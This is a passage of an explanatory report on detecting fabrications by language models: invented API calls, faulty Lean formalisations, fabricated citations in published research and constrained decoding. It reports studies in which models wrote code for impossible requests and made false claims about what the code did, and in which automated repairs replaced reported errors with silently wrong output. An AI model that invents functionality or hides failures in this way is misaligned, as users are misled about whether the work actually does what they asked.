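| Nonexistent function | `df.remove_nulls()` in pandas, a Python library for tables of data | The real function is `dropna()` |
| Real function, wrong object | `shutdownNow()` on a Java `BlockingQueue` | The function belongs to `ExecutorService` |
| Nonexistent or wrong parameter | `CountVectorizer(punctuation_pattern=r'\W')` in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library | There is a `token_pattern` but no `punctuation_pattern` |
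| Outdated interface | `tf.Session()` in TensorFlow, another machine-learning library | Version 2 moved it elsewhere |

The Java error is easy to overlook because programs often use a `BlockingQueue` and an `ExecutorService` together. MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model with 428 billion parameters, made this error on a task that Java's standard library can solve. The same answer also called `CompletableFuture.delayedRun`, which does not exist but resembles the real `delayedExecutor`.

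The TensorFlow call was correct in version 1, and much public code still contains it. A checker therefore needs the list of functions for the installed version.

### How the language makes an error loud or silent

In a statically typed language, such as Java or Rust, a compiler works out the type of every value before the program runs. The type determines which methods a value has, a method being a function that belongs to an object. These two lines of Java do not compile:

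```java
String name = "Ada";
name.reverse();
```

Java's `StringBuilder` class has a `reverse` method, but `String` does not. If a model writes code that calls `reverse` on a `String`, the compiler reports that it cannot find the method, and no part of the program runs.

The same mistake in Python looks like this:

```python
name = "Ada"
name.reverse()
```

Python lists have a `reverse` method, but strings do not. If a program calls `reverse` on a string, Python stops with an error only when it reaches that call. If the call is in code that handles a rare failure, the program could run for months before anyone discovers the problem.

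Assigning to a misspelled attribute usually causes no error in Python at all:

```python
session = requests.Session()
session.max_redirect = 5
```

The Python library `requests` fetches web pages, and its `max_redirects` attribute limits how many times a site can forward the program to another address. If a model misspells that name when setting the limit, Python creates a new attribute that nothing else uses, and the limit stays at its default of 30.

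JavaScript functions often ignore options they do not recognise:

```javascript
const options = { method: "POST", timeout: 5000 };
fetch(url, options);
```

`fetch`, which sends a request over the web, has no `timeout` option, so the request goes out without the five-second limit the programmer wanted. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types, rejects the unknown option if it is written directly in the call to `fetch`. But it accepts the two lines above because it does not apply that check to options that the program first stores in a variable.

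A Python function normally rejects an unknown named parameter when the call runs, but its author can write it to accept any name. This made it hard for Erfanian and colleagues to find Python code for their benchmark in which an invented parameter caused an error. They ended up with 22 such examples, compared with 86 in TypeScript.

Even a strict compiler checks only names and types. In Java, `numbers.remove(1)` on a list of integers removes the element at position 1, not the number 1. If a model generates this call where the number 1 should be removed, the code compiles but deletes the wrong item.

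Dasu and colleagues estimated how much invented code a toolchain would stop. They gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that nobody could fulfil, such as using a library that does not exist or writing an algorithm that a theorem rules out. The models wrote code anyway in 54% of cases. Of all the answers in the study that contained invented code, 47% tried to install, import or call something that does not exist. Another 43% used only real functions and would run, but a comment, a function name or the explanation made a false claim about what the code did.

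When the request named a nonexistent package or feature, 77% of the invented answers would fail in this way, but 18% would still run because the model had written ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it. A compiler would not catch these.

The wording of a request also affected how often the models wrote invented code. They did so for 64% of impossible requests that asked for an example for internal documentation, but for only 43% of those from someone learning the language. The models seem more likely to accept a false premise when the task sounds like routine work.

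### Static analysis of Python code

Static analysis examines a program without running it, which gives Python programmers some of the protection of a compiler. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two common tools, Mypy and Pyright, along with a grammar they built from libraries' documentation. They applied these to code that six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen3 8B, wrote for three sets of tasks that require Python libraries. The methods detected between 14% and 85% of the library errors, depending on the model and the tasks.

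A tool can flag a faulty program for the wrong reason, so the researchers also examined a sample of about 200 errors from each set by hand and judged whether static analysis could plausibly have caught each one. The table gives the results for Mypy and Pyright together.

| Tasks | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Could plausibly be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
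| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column gives the study's estimate of the most errors that better tools could catch. This is far more than today's tools catch, but between about a quarter and a half of the errors would remain. Some of these depend on data the tool doesn't have. For example, a program may fail because a filter removed every row of a table, which can't be predicted from the code alone.

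Ambiguous requests in the benchmarks also lower the best achievable result. In Odex and BigCodeBench, they caused more than a third of the sampled errors, and the ambiguity was often about the format of the input or output. When the format was unclear, the model guessed it wrongly rather than inventing part of a library.

The researchers then gave the failed programs and the tools' error reports to another model, o3-mini, and asked it to repair the programs. Of GPT-4's programs for the 1,000 tasks in DS-1000, 768 ran before the repair and 821 ran after a repair guided by Pyright. But the number of correct programs rose only from 477 to 487, while the number that ran and gave a wrong answer rose from 291 to 334. As with the repaired SMILES strings, most of the repairs replaced a reported error with one that produced no error message.

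Repair by o3-mini did not reliably remove invented features either. Their share of the remaining errors fell sharply on DS-1000, changed little on BigCodeBench, and rose for five of the six models on Odex. A rising share does not necessarily mean there were more invented features, since o3-mini may have fixed other errors more easily.

### Checking names against documentation

A compiler usually needs a whole project, but a model often writes only a fragment. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that checks fragments of Java code for Android against the official documentation. They tested it on migrations, in which a model replaces an outdated function with its successor.

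In one migration, the old function took a number that described the type of sound to play. The new one takes an object that the program must first build. In simplified form, the model wrote:

```java
new AudioAttributes.Builder()
    .setStreamType(streamType)
    .setContentType(AudioAttributes.CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM)
    .build();
```

Hallucination Inspector starts from a table of every public class in Android, with its constants, its methods and each method's return type. It looks up single names directly and finds that `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM` does not exist.

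The tool checks a chain of calls from left to right. It determines the type of the first object, here `Builder`, and checks that this type has the method being called. If it does, the tool checks the next call against the type that the method returns. `setStreamType` belongs to another Android class and `Builder` lacks it, so the tool reports an error. It also reports an error when a chain continues after a method that returns nothing.

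The test used 51 migrations by each of two open-weight models. Every error the tool reported was real, and it found 73% of the errors in one model's code and 90% in the other's. GPT-5-mini, acting as a reviewer, found 67% and 56% respectively, and between a third and a half of its reports were false alarms. Most of the errors the tool missed were calls to real methods with arguments of the wrong types, because it does not yet check arguments.

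Tileria and colleagues also show that similarity to a correct answer is a poor test of whether code is correct. One migration with an invented name scored 0.96 out of 1 on CodeBLEU, a common measure of code similarity. A single wrong name changes very little of the text, even though it stops the program from compiling.

### Models as reviewers

Erfanian and colleagues measured how well stronger models find invented names by reading code. Their benchmark has 1,951 pairs in seven languages. Each pair consists of real code from GitHub and a copy with one invented function, parameter, variable or import. The researchers ran both versions and kept a pair only if the original worked and the copy failed with the expected error.

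Eight models then judged each version separately. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, accepting the original and rejecting the copy in 92.1% of pairs. GPT-5.2-Codex did so in 88.2% of pairs and GPT-4o mini in 52.3%, while guessing would give 25%. Opus 4.5 did worst on invented imports, judging 83.4% of those pairs correctly, compared with 94.6% for invented methods.

These rates probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary code, because the benchmark keeps only pairs that had already misled other models. Still, running the code exposes every error in the benchmark, because the researchers selected the pairs by running them. A model's review is more useful for code that a developer cannot easily run.

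### Interfaces that change after training

Libraries keep changing after a model's training data ends. A developer can put the new rules into the prompt, but the model may still follow the old ones. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested this on 11 models with 270 changes to Python libraries, all made after the models' training data ended. In 45 cases a new function replaced an old one, in 128 an existing function changed, and in 97 the function was entirely new.

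When the prompt only described the change, 74.6% of answers tried to use the new interface, and 42.6% of those ran. With the full documentation, 92.9% tried to use it, and 66.4% of those ran. Documentation made the largest difference, but asking the models to reason first and then check their own code also helped, raising the share of attempts that ran to about 74%.

Functions whose parameters had changed caused the most trouble. Even with documentation, only 58% of the programs that tried to use the new version ran. These functions keep their names, so the model's old knowledge still seems to apply.

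Ashik and colleagues report that, for new functions, models invented a different function in 12 of the 19 attempts (63%) where they failed to use the requested one. Those 12 cases were about 1% of the 1,067 attempts in the most favourable setting, in which the models had the documentation and checked their own work.

When a model ignores a library update, its code may still run without errors. Given the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `numpy.unique`, and Python reported no error because the older function still works. Such code fails only if a later version of the library removes the old function.

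A model can also give a real parameter an invented value. GPT-4o mini chose the correct new function from SciPy, a library for scientific computing, but set its `rule` parameter to `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`. A type checker that expects any string would accept the misspelling, but SciPy rejects it when the line runs.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In Lean, one of the most widely used proof assistants, a person or a model writes the statement and its proof in a formal language. Proofs can cite theorems from Mathlib, a large shared library.

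Lean immediately rejects a proof that cites an invented theorem. In an example from *Construction-Verification* (2026), a model had to prove that the convex hull of a set, defined as the smallest convex set containing it, equals the intersection of all convex sets containing it. The model tried to finish the proof in one line by citing `convexHull_eq_sInter`, which does not exist. Mathlib does have `convexHull_eq_iInter`, which differs by one letter.

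Unknown names are a common cause of failure. They were the first error in about 49% of Gemini 3 Pro's failed proofs in *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs about software. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026), they accounted for 34.4% of GPT-5.4's failures on one set of mathematical statements. For example, one model wrote `SimpleGroup` where Mathlib has `IsSimpleGroup`. The names are not always invented, however. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) notes that Lean gives the same error when a theorem exists but the model leaves out its namespace, the prefix that identifies which part of the library the theorem belongs to.

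If Lean accepts a complete proof, the statement written in Lean is true. But that statement may not be what the person meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that the cube of every negative integer is negative, and a model writes:

```lean
theorem cube_neg (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n ^ 3 < 0 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

`Nat` is Lean's type for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. None of them satisfies the assumption `n < 0`, so the theorem applies to no number and Lean accepts the proof. The model should have used `Int`, the type for all integers.

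Other mistakes make a statement false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (here, a closed and bounded set of numbers) attains its maximum. If the formal version omits the condition that the set is not empty, it is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. Nobody can prove the false version, and failed attempts may reveal the mistake, which doesn't happen when a mistake makes a statement true for a trivial reason.

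*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often the meaning changes. Models translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written some of the translations, then judged whether each translation that compiled kept the original meaning.

An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and access to Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled (87.2%). The judges accepted 131 of them (57.7% of all statements). Human reviewers agreed that 54 of the other 67 were wrong, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled did not match the textbook.

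One of these translations concerned a set of square matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. The textbook concludes that the set must contain the identity matrix. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The conclusion is therefore false in the Lean version, because a set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity matrix.

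Feedback from Lean helped the agent write more correct translations, but it also led to many more silent errors, meaning translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 translations that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45 and rejected 9. With Lean's error messages as its only tool, it wrote 203 that compiled, of which the judges accepted 127 and rejected 76.

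A long repair was a useful warning sign. When the agent had feedback, the judges accepted 83% of the translations it finished within two steps, but 11.5% of those that took 19 steps or more. A harness could therefore send a translation to a person if it takes many attempts to compile.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these translations in total. A closer review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found that only 4 of the 54 contained translation errors. In most of the other cases, the judge had rejected a correct translation or the textbook statement was faulty or ambiguous.

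Zhang and colleagues explain this with a formula. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are wrong, f the share of correct translations that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are real errors, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. A judge that was useful for an older model can therefore produce mostly false alarms for a better one.

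The four confirmed errors are 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's compiled translations and 1.4% of Opus 5.5's. The true rates may be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the review missed about one error in six when the researchers tested it against human labels. The textbooks are freely available online, so both models may also have seen them in training.

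## Fabricated citations and wrong reference numbers

No program has to check that the papers in a reference list exist, whereas Lean looks up every theorem a proof cites and `pip` looks up every package a command names. Typesetting software formats whatever authors, title and journal the writer supplies, so an invented entry looks as neat as a real one. Reviewers could search for each reference, but few have the time. Most invented references are therefore still undetected when the citing paper is published.

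### The parts of a reference

A reference usually gives the authors, title, journal or conference, and year, and often an identifier. The most common identifier is the DOI, a permanent code that a publisher registers for each paper. A model writes these parts one after another, and each can be likely given the earlier ones even if no paper has all of them.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors*, calls such a combination a chimeric reference. In one example, a survey cites a real language-processing method called REPE but gives the wrong authors, an altered title, the wrong conference and the wrong DOI. The DOI does begin with the correct prefix for the conference's publisher.

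Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 invented citations from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had found them in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers it scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

| Main fault | Citations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | An article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real journal |
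| Real and invented details mixed | 27 | A real paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| Another paper's identifier | 4 | A working link to a paper with a different title and authors |
| Unfilled template | 2 | An author called "Firstname Lastname" |
| Plausible title only | 1 | A nonexistent article on a real researcher's usual subject |

Ansari's coding procedure gave every citation a second fault category, so the reported share of citations with at least two kinds of fault, 100 out of 100, could not have been lower. The second categories still show that 29 citations had, as their secondary fault, a working identifier that belonged to another paper.

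### Audits of biomedical papers and preprints

The best-known audit is a letter in The Lancet from May 2026 by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. They examined about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the title and other details in the reference. If a mismatch remained after several filters, the software searched for the title in four databases. It counted the reference as fabricated only if the title was in none of them. A reference to a real paper with the wrong identifier counted as an ordinary error.

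Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025, and by early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it was one in 277, about ten times the 2023 level. News reports often give a twelvefold rise, which refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That rate rose from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

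The software's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated were false alarms. If that rate applies to the whole set, about 364 of the 4,046 flagged references were not fabricated. Spread evenly over all the papers, these false alarms would amount to 1.5 per 10,000 papers. Subtracting them would lower the 2023 figure from 4 to about 2.5 and the 2026 figure from 56.9 to 55.4, so false alarms of this kind cannot explain the rise.

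Precision does not measure how many fabrications the software missed. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* notes that the software checked only references with a PubMed number, which excluded 23% of all references. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the excluded references probably contain many more fabrications.

Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too few details of its method (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). By February, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with fabricated references. Two former journal editors argued in The Lancet that journals should retract any such paper. Topaz prefers a correction when the findings don't depend on the reference, and points out that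 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger figure, an estimated 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. Zhao and colleagues searched databases for the titles of 111 million references from four archives, arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science and law) and PubMed Central. Even before ChatGPT, some titles had no match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so they used that earlier failure rate as a baseline and attributed the later excess to fabrication.

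By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. This came to 12,738 references that month. The annual figure assumes the trend continued until December. Almost two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the researchers had examined a tenth of the papers.

Existing safeguards removed few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When they traced bioRxiv preprints to the versions that journals later published, 85.3% of the suspect references were still there.

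### Audits of computer science conferences

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing. Software flagged any reference to a conference paper or arXiv preprint whose title had no close match in four databases, and the researchers checked the flagged papers by hand. The number of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, 3.7% of papers had at least one.

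The problem continued in 2026. ACL, another of the three conferences, reported that its organisers had found citations to nonexistent literature in over 100 accepted papers during final checks before publication (ACL, 2026).

For *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built a program called RefChecker and ran it on papers from three machine-learning conferences and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They counted a reference as a likely fabrication only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong, and ignored errors in the year or venue. Usually less than 1% of references met this definition, but about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two that did.

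### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Papers | What counts as fabricated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical, early 2026 | Has a PubMed number, but its title is in none of four databases | 0.36% of papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four archives, August 2025 | Unmatched titles above the earlier baseline | 0.21% to 1.91% of references |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | Software cannot verify it and staff agree | 1.1% of papers |
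| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | No such work, or substantially wrong authors | About 5% of papers, counting only those with two or more |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025 | No such paper, or at least two key details wrong | 3.7% of papers |
| İlter | 50 surveys about language models, 2025–26 | A manual check finds no such work | 0.14% of references, 8% of papers |

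A rate per paper is usually much higher than a rate per reference, because each paper has many references. If a share p of references were fabricated, independently of one another, the share of papers with at least one among n references would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The surveys that İlter examined have about 186 references each. If each reference had an independent probability of 0.0014 of being fabricated, about 23% of the papers would contain at least one fabrication, but only 4 of the 50 (8%) did. Two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications. The same rate per reference can therefore result from many papers with one fabrication each or a few papers with many.

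Definitions affect the estimates even more. Zhao and colleagues and Topaz and colleagues both examined PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of the references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for August, about 20 times as high. Some of the gap must come from references without PubMed numbers, which only Zhao and colleagues included. Their estimate also includes the effect of any other change that made titles harder to match after 2022, such as more citations of sources that the databases do not cover.

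The two figures for NeurIPS 2025 also differ widely. GPTZero found at least one fabrication in 1.1% of papers, while Russinovich and colleagues found at least two in about 5%. GPTZero's staff confirmed each case by hand, which may have removed doubtful ones. RefChecker also counts real papers cited with badly wrong author lists.

Some audits have reported their own errors as fabrications. The first version of İlter's paper, from January 2026, reported that 17% of the citations in the 50 surveys could not be traced. İlter's software had read the references from PDF files and often lost the spaces between words. When a DOI was joined to the next word this way, the software looked up the combined text and reported the DOI as invented. It also treated fragments of tables as references.

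In November, İlter repeated the audit using the source files for the PDFs. The rate fell to 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. None of the 939 citations labeled phantoms in the first version was fabricated. Nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers from which the first version had extracted no citations.

### How much of the rise comes from language models

The timing suggests that language models contributed. In both large audits, fabricated references increased most sharply from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues note that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper, so some delay is expected. Zhao and colleagues also found more unmatched references in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. The correlation was 0.44, so estimated AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields.

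This evidence concerns the overall rise and does not show what caused any one reference. People published references to nonexistent papers before ChatGPT. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a 2022 USENIX Security paper that cites a conference paper absent from the proceedings of the conference named in the reference. Topaz and colleagues also list as possible causes deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts.

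Authors can also copy a fabricated reference from a database. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper about attacks on language models listed in Google Scholar, and at least two real papers cite it. The listing resembles an invented package name that somebody later registers. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so a fabrication that enough authors copied would pass their test and could affect their estimate.

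A model can copy such errors too. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fabrications to the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected the reference. The model may have learned the false reference from that version instead of inventing it.

### Models that can search

A model with a search tool can look up a reference instead of relying on its memory. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete reference for each. All three models could search the web and did so for 97% of requests.

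Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. Of the individual fields, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly correct, 1.8% were fabricated, and 1.0% belonged to a different paper or version. The models were much less accurate on recent papers, which they were unlikely to have seen in training.

| Correct | Highly cited papers | Rarely cited papers | Papers from 2025–26 |
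|---|---|---|---|
| All fields together | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Page numbers | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |

Across all the papers, the models gave the right DOI in 75.5% of cases and left it out in 16.0%, where the reader can at least see that it is missing. About one in ten of the DOIs they did supply was wrong.

This test does not measure how often a model invents a paper, because every request named a real one. In earlier studies, where models had to supply references without using search, fabrication rates ranged from 14% to 95%, depending on the model and the task.

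Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a tool that fetches a paper's official record. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3% when a model first wrote a reference using search and then revised it in a separate step using the record. Giving the model search and the tool in a single step helped less and introduced errors into more fields that had been correct. The tool looks up records by identifier or title, so a wrong identifier could fetch an accurate record for the wrong paper.

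Models with search cite web pages more often than formal references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten older systems, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work. Between 3% and 13% of all the links both failed and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, so those pages probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real ones.

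More searching did not always lead to fewer invented links. Google's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, had the highest rate of apparently invented links, at 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend the addresses of several pages it has read, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system.

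Giving models a link checker cut the share of broken links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected. The checker tests only whether a page loads, so a link to an irrelevant page passes.

### Dense and sparse numbering

A lookup is more likely to catch a wrong identifier when only a small share of the possible identifiers are in use. Very few possible UUIDs are in use, so looking up a UUID with a wrong digit almost always finds nothing. PubMed numbers its records consecutively, and most numbers up to about 40 million lead to a record, so a number with a wrong digit usually leads to a different paper's record.

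arXiv also numbers its papers in order, starting again each month. An identifier gives the year and month, followed by a five-digit number. Suppose that a month has 24,000 papers and a model should cite number 12345. There are 45 ways to get one of the five digits wrong. Changing any of the last four digits gives a number between 10000 and 19999, and all of these belong to papers. Changing the first digit to 0 or 2 also gives a real paper, while 3 to 9 do not. So 38 of the 45 errors (84%) lead to another paper, and a lookup catches only the other seven.

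A lookup catches more errors when the entire number is random. In the same month, 24,000 of the 99,999 possible numbers are in use, so a lookup would catch 76% of random ones. A model that has seen many arXiv numbers would probably produce more numbers in the lower range, where the papers are.

DOIs are sparser because, after a prefix for the organisation that registered it, a DOI can contain almost any string the publisher chooses. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) asked a model for details of 50 publications. The model supplied 12 DOIs, of which eight led nowhere and four led to the wrong records. Some publishers number their articles in sequence within a DOI, which may make it easier to produce a real one by accident.

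In published papers, İlter's second audit found 19 real papers cited with a DOI that belonged to another work, and only 5 cited with a DOI that did not resolve. Many of these errors may come from people or software copying a real DOI from the wrong record, rather than from a model inventing one.

A program can catch a wrong number, even in a dense scheme, by looking it up and checking whether the title and authors on record match those in the reference. A reader who clicks on a working link sees a real paper and may look no further. In a chimeric reference, however, the number may be correct while other details are wrong. Two of the nine that İlter found had the correct arXiv number for the paper they distorted, so looking up the number alone seemed to confirm them.

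### Check digits

Some numbering schemes include a check digit, which a program can calculate from the other digits without looking anything up. One example is the CAS number, which chemists and suppliers use to identify substances. Caffeine's is 58-08-2, where the final 2 is the check digit. To verify it, multiply the other digits by 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting from the right, and add the results:

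8 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 8 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 52

The last digit of the sum is 2, so the number is valid. A check digit makes most wrong numbers fail the validity test, even without a list of existing numbers. PubMed and arXiv numbers have no check digit.

The scheme is good at catching slips. It detects any swap of two different neighbouring digits before the check digit, because the swap changes the sum by the difference between them. It also catches most single wrong digits. Of the 45 ways to change one digit in caffeine's number, only two leave the check digit correct. One of them puts a zero at the start, which the format does not allow. The other is 58-58-2:

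8 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 8 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 62

CAS number 58-58-2 belongs to puromycin dihydrochloride, a toxic antibiotic that laboratories use to kill cells. It differs by one digit from the number for caffeine, 58-08-2, so an order for caffeine with that wrong digit would pass both the check-digit test and a catalogue lookup.

A model that does not know a substance's CAS number may invent one. If the check digit is random, an invented number has a one in ten chance of passing the check. Suppose that 20% of the CAS numbers a model writes are wrong. If all the wrong numbers are random, the check catches 90% of them, and 2.4% of the numbers that pass are wrong. If half of the wrong numbers are instead real numbers for other substances, which always pass, the check catches only 45% of the errors, and 12% of the numbers that pass are wrong.

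### How well citation checkers work

Several programs now check whole reference lists by extracting the references from a document, searching for them in databases and reporting any mismatches. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of these programs on 104 references from three documents. Their manual check had found 71 genuine references and 33 with problems, such as an unverifiable title or a wrong DOI.

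| Checker | Problem references caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

About a third of the references in this test had problems, far more than in a typical paper. If only 1% had problems and RefChecker's error rates stayed the same, about 2% of its warnings would be correct, by the formula that Zhang and colleagues applied to judges of Lean translations. RefChecker would raise about 50 false alarms on a paper with 100 references, one of them bad.

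The error rates may be lower on ordinary papers. When İlter took references directly from source files, software confirmed 93% of them without human help. But most of the warnings that people have checked were false. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabrication in 10% of the papers their software flagged. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references, or about 6%, were fabricated.

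A paper with several flagged references is more likely to contain a fabricated one than a paper with a single flag. Among the papers that Sakai and colleagues checked, 5% of those with one flagged reference contained a fabrication, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Errors in reading a PDF or gaps in a database can cause false flags, but they rarely affect several references at once, whereas an author who accepts one invented reference may well accept others.

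ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, used such a system for its 2026 papers. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) reports a "significant false positive rate". For instance, the system flagged papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated. At least three people therefore reviewed each flagged paper before the organisers could reject it, and authors could appeal.

Checkers also miss chimeric references, because these resemble real ones. İlter's software classified eight of the 13 fabrications as partial matches, the same category as real papers with slightly different titles. Comparing authors identified only two of the nine chimeric references. For five others, the altered title no longer led to the real paper, so the software had no correct author list to compare against. İlter had to read the entries to find them.

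These checks don't show whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones. If a model cites a real trial of one drug as evidence about another, with the correct authors, title and DOI, a citation checker will accept the reference, and someone has to read the trial to find the error.

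## What constrained decoding guarantees and what it distorts

Constrained decoding enforces a set of rules while a model is writing, whereas compilers and citation checkers examine finished text. Developers use it to make models write valid JSON, database queries and tool calls. It guarantees that every finished string obeys the rules, but it also changes how often the model writes each permitted string, sometimes in favour of a wrong one.

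### The masking algorithm

The usual method is masking. Before the model writes each token, a program does four things:

1. It works out the state of the parser after the text so far.
2. It finds every token that could still lead to an accepted string.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It renormalises, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one, and then draws a token.

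Suppose a grammar accepts only `{"paid": true}` and `{"paid": false}`, and the model has written everything through the colon. It assigns a probability of 0.75 to a quotation mark, which would begin `"yes"`, 0.20 to `true` and 0.05 to `false`. Masking removes the quotation mark and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.25, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. The program allows the token that ends the output only when the text is a complete string that the grammar accepts.

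Constrained decoding guarantees only that finished output follows the rules in the checker. If the model reaches a length limit before it finishes, the output may be an unusable fragment. Output that follows the rules can still be factually wrong, for example by recording that a customer has paid when they have not.

### Tokens that do not match the grammar's symbols

A grammar is written in symbols, such as brackets and keywords, but a model's token may contain only part of a symbol. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small language with the operators `bvand`, `bvor` and `bvlshr`. If the model has written `bv`, the parser has not yet received a complete operator, so its state is the same as before the `b`. The checker must therefore also track the unfinished symbol, which in this case can continue only with `a`, `o` or `l`.

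A token can also span several symbols, like the SMILES token `[C@@H]3[C@H](` from an earlier section. Before permitting such a token, the checker must run its symbols through the parser in order and confirm that each is legal. Doing this separately for every token in a large vocabulary, at every decoding step, would be slow.

*PackMonitor* restricts package names to those on a list. It speeds up the search for allowed tokens by arranging the vocabulary in a tree, where tokens that begin with the same characters share a branch. If no listed package name can continue with `x`, the program discards every token that starts with `x` in one step.

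A simpler checker could permit only tokens that match exactly one symbol. But a model that usually writes a quotation mark and a colon as a single token would then have to write them as two, a sequence it may rarely have seen in training.

### How masking changes the probabilities

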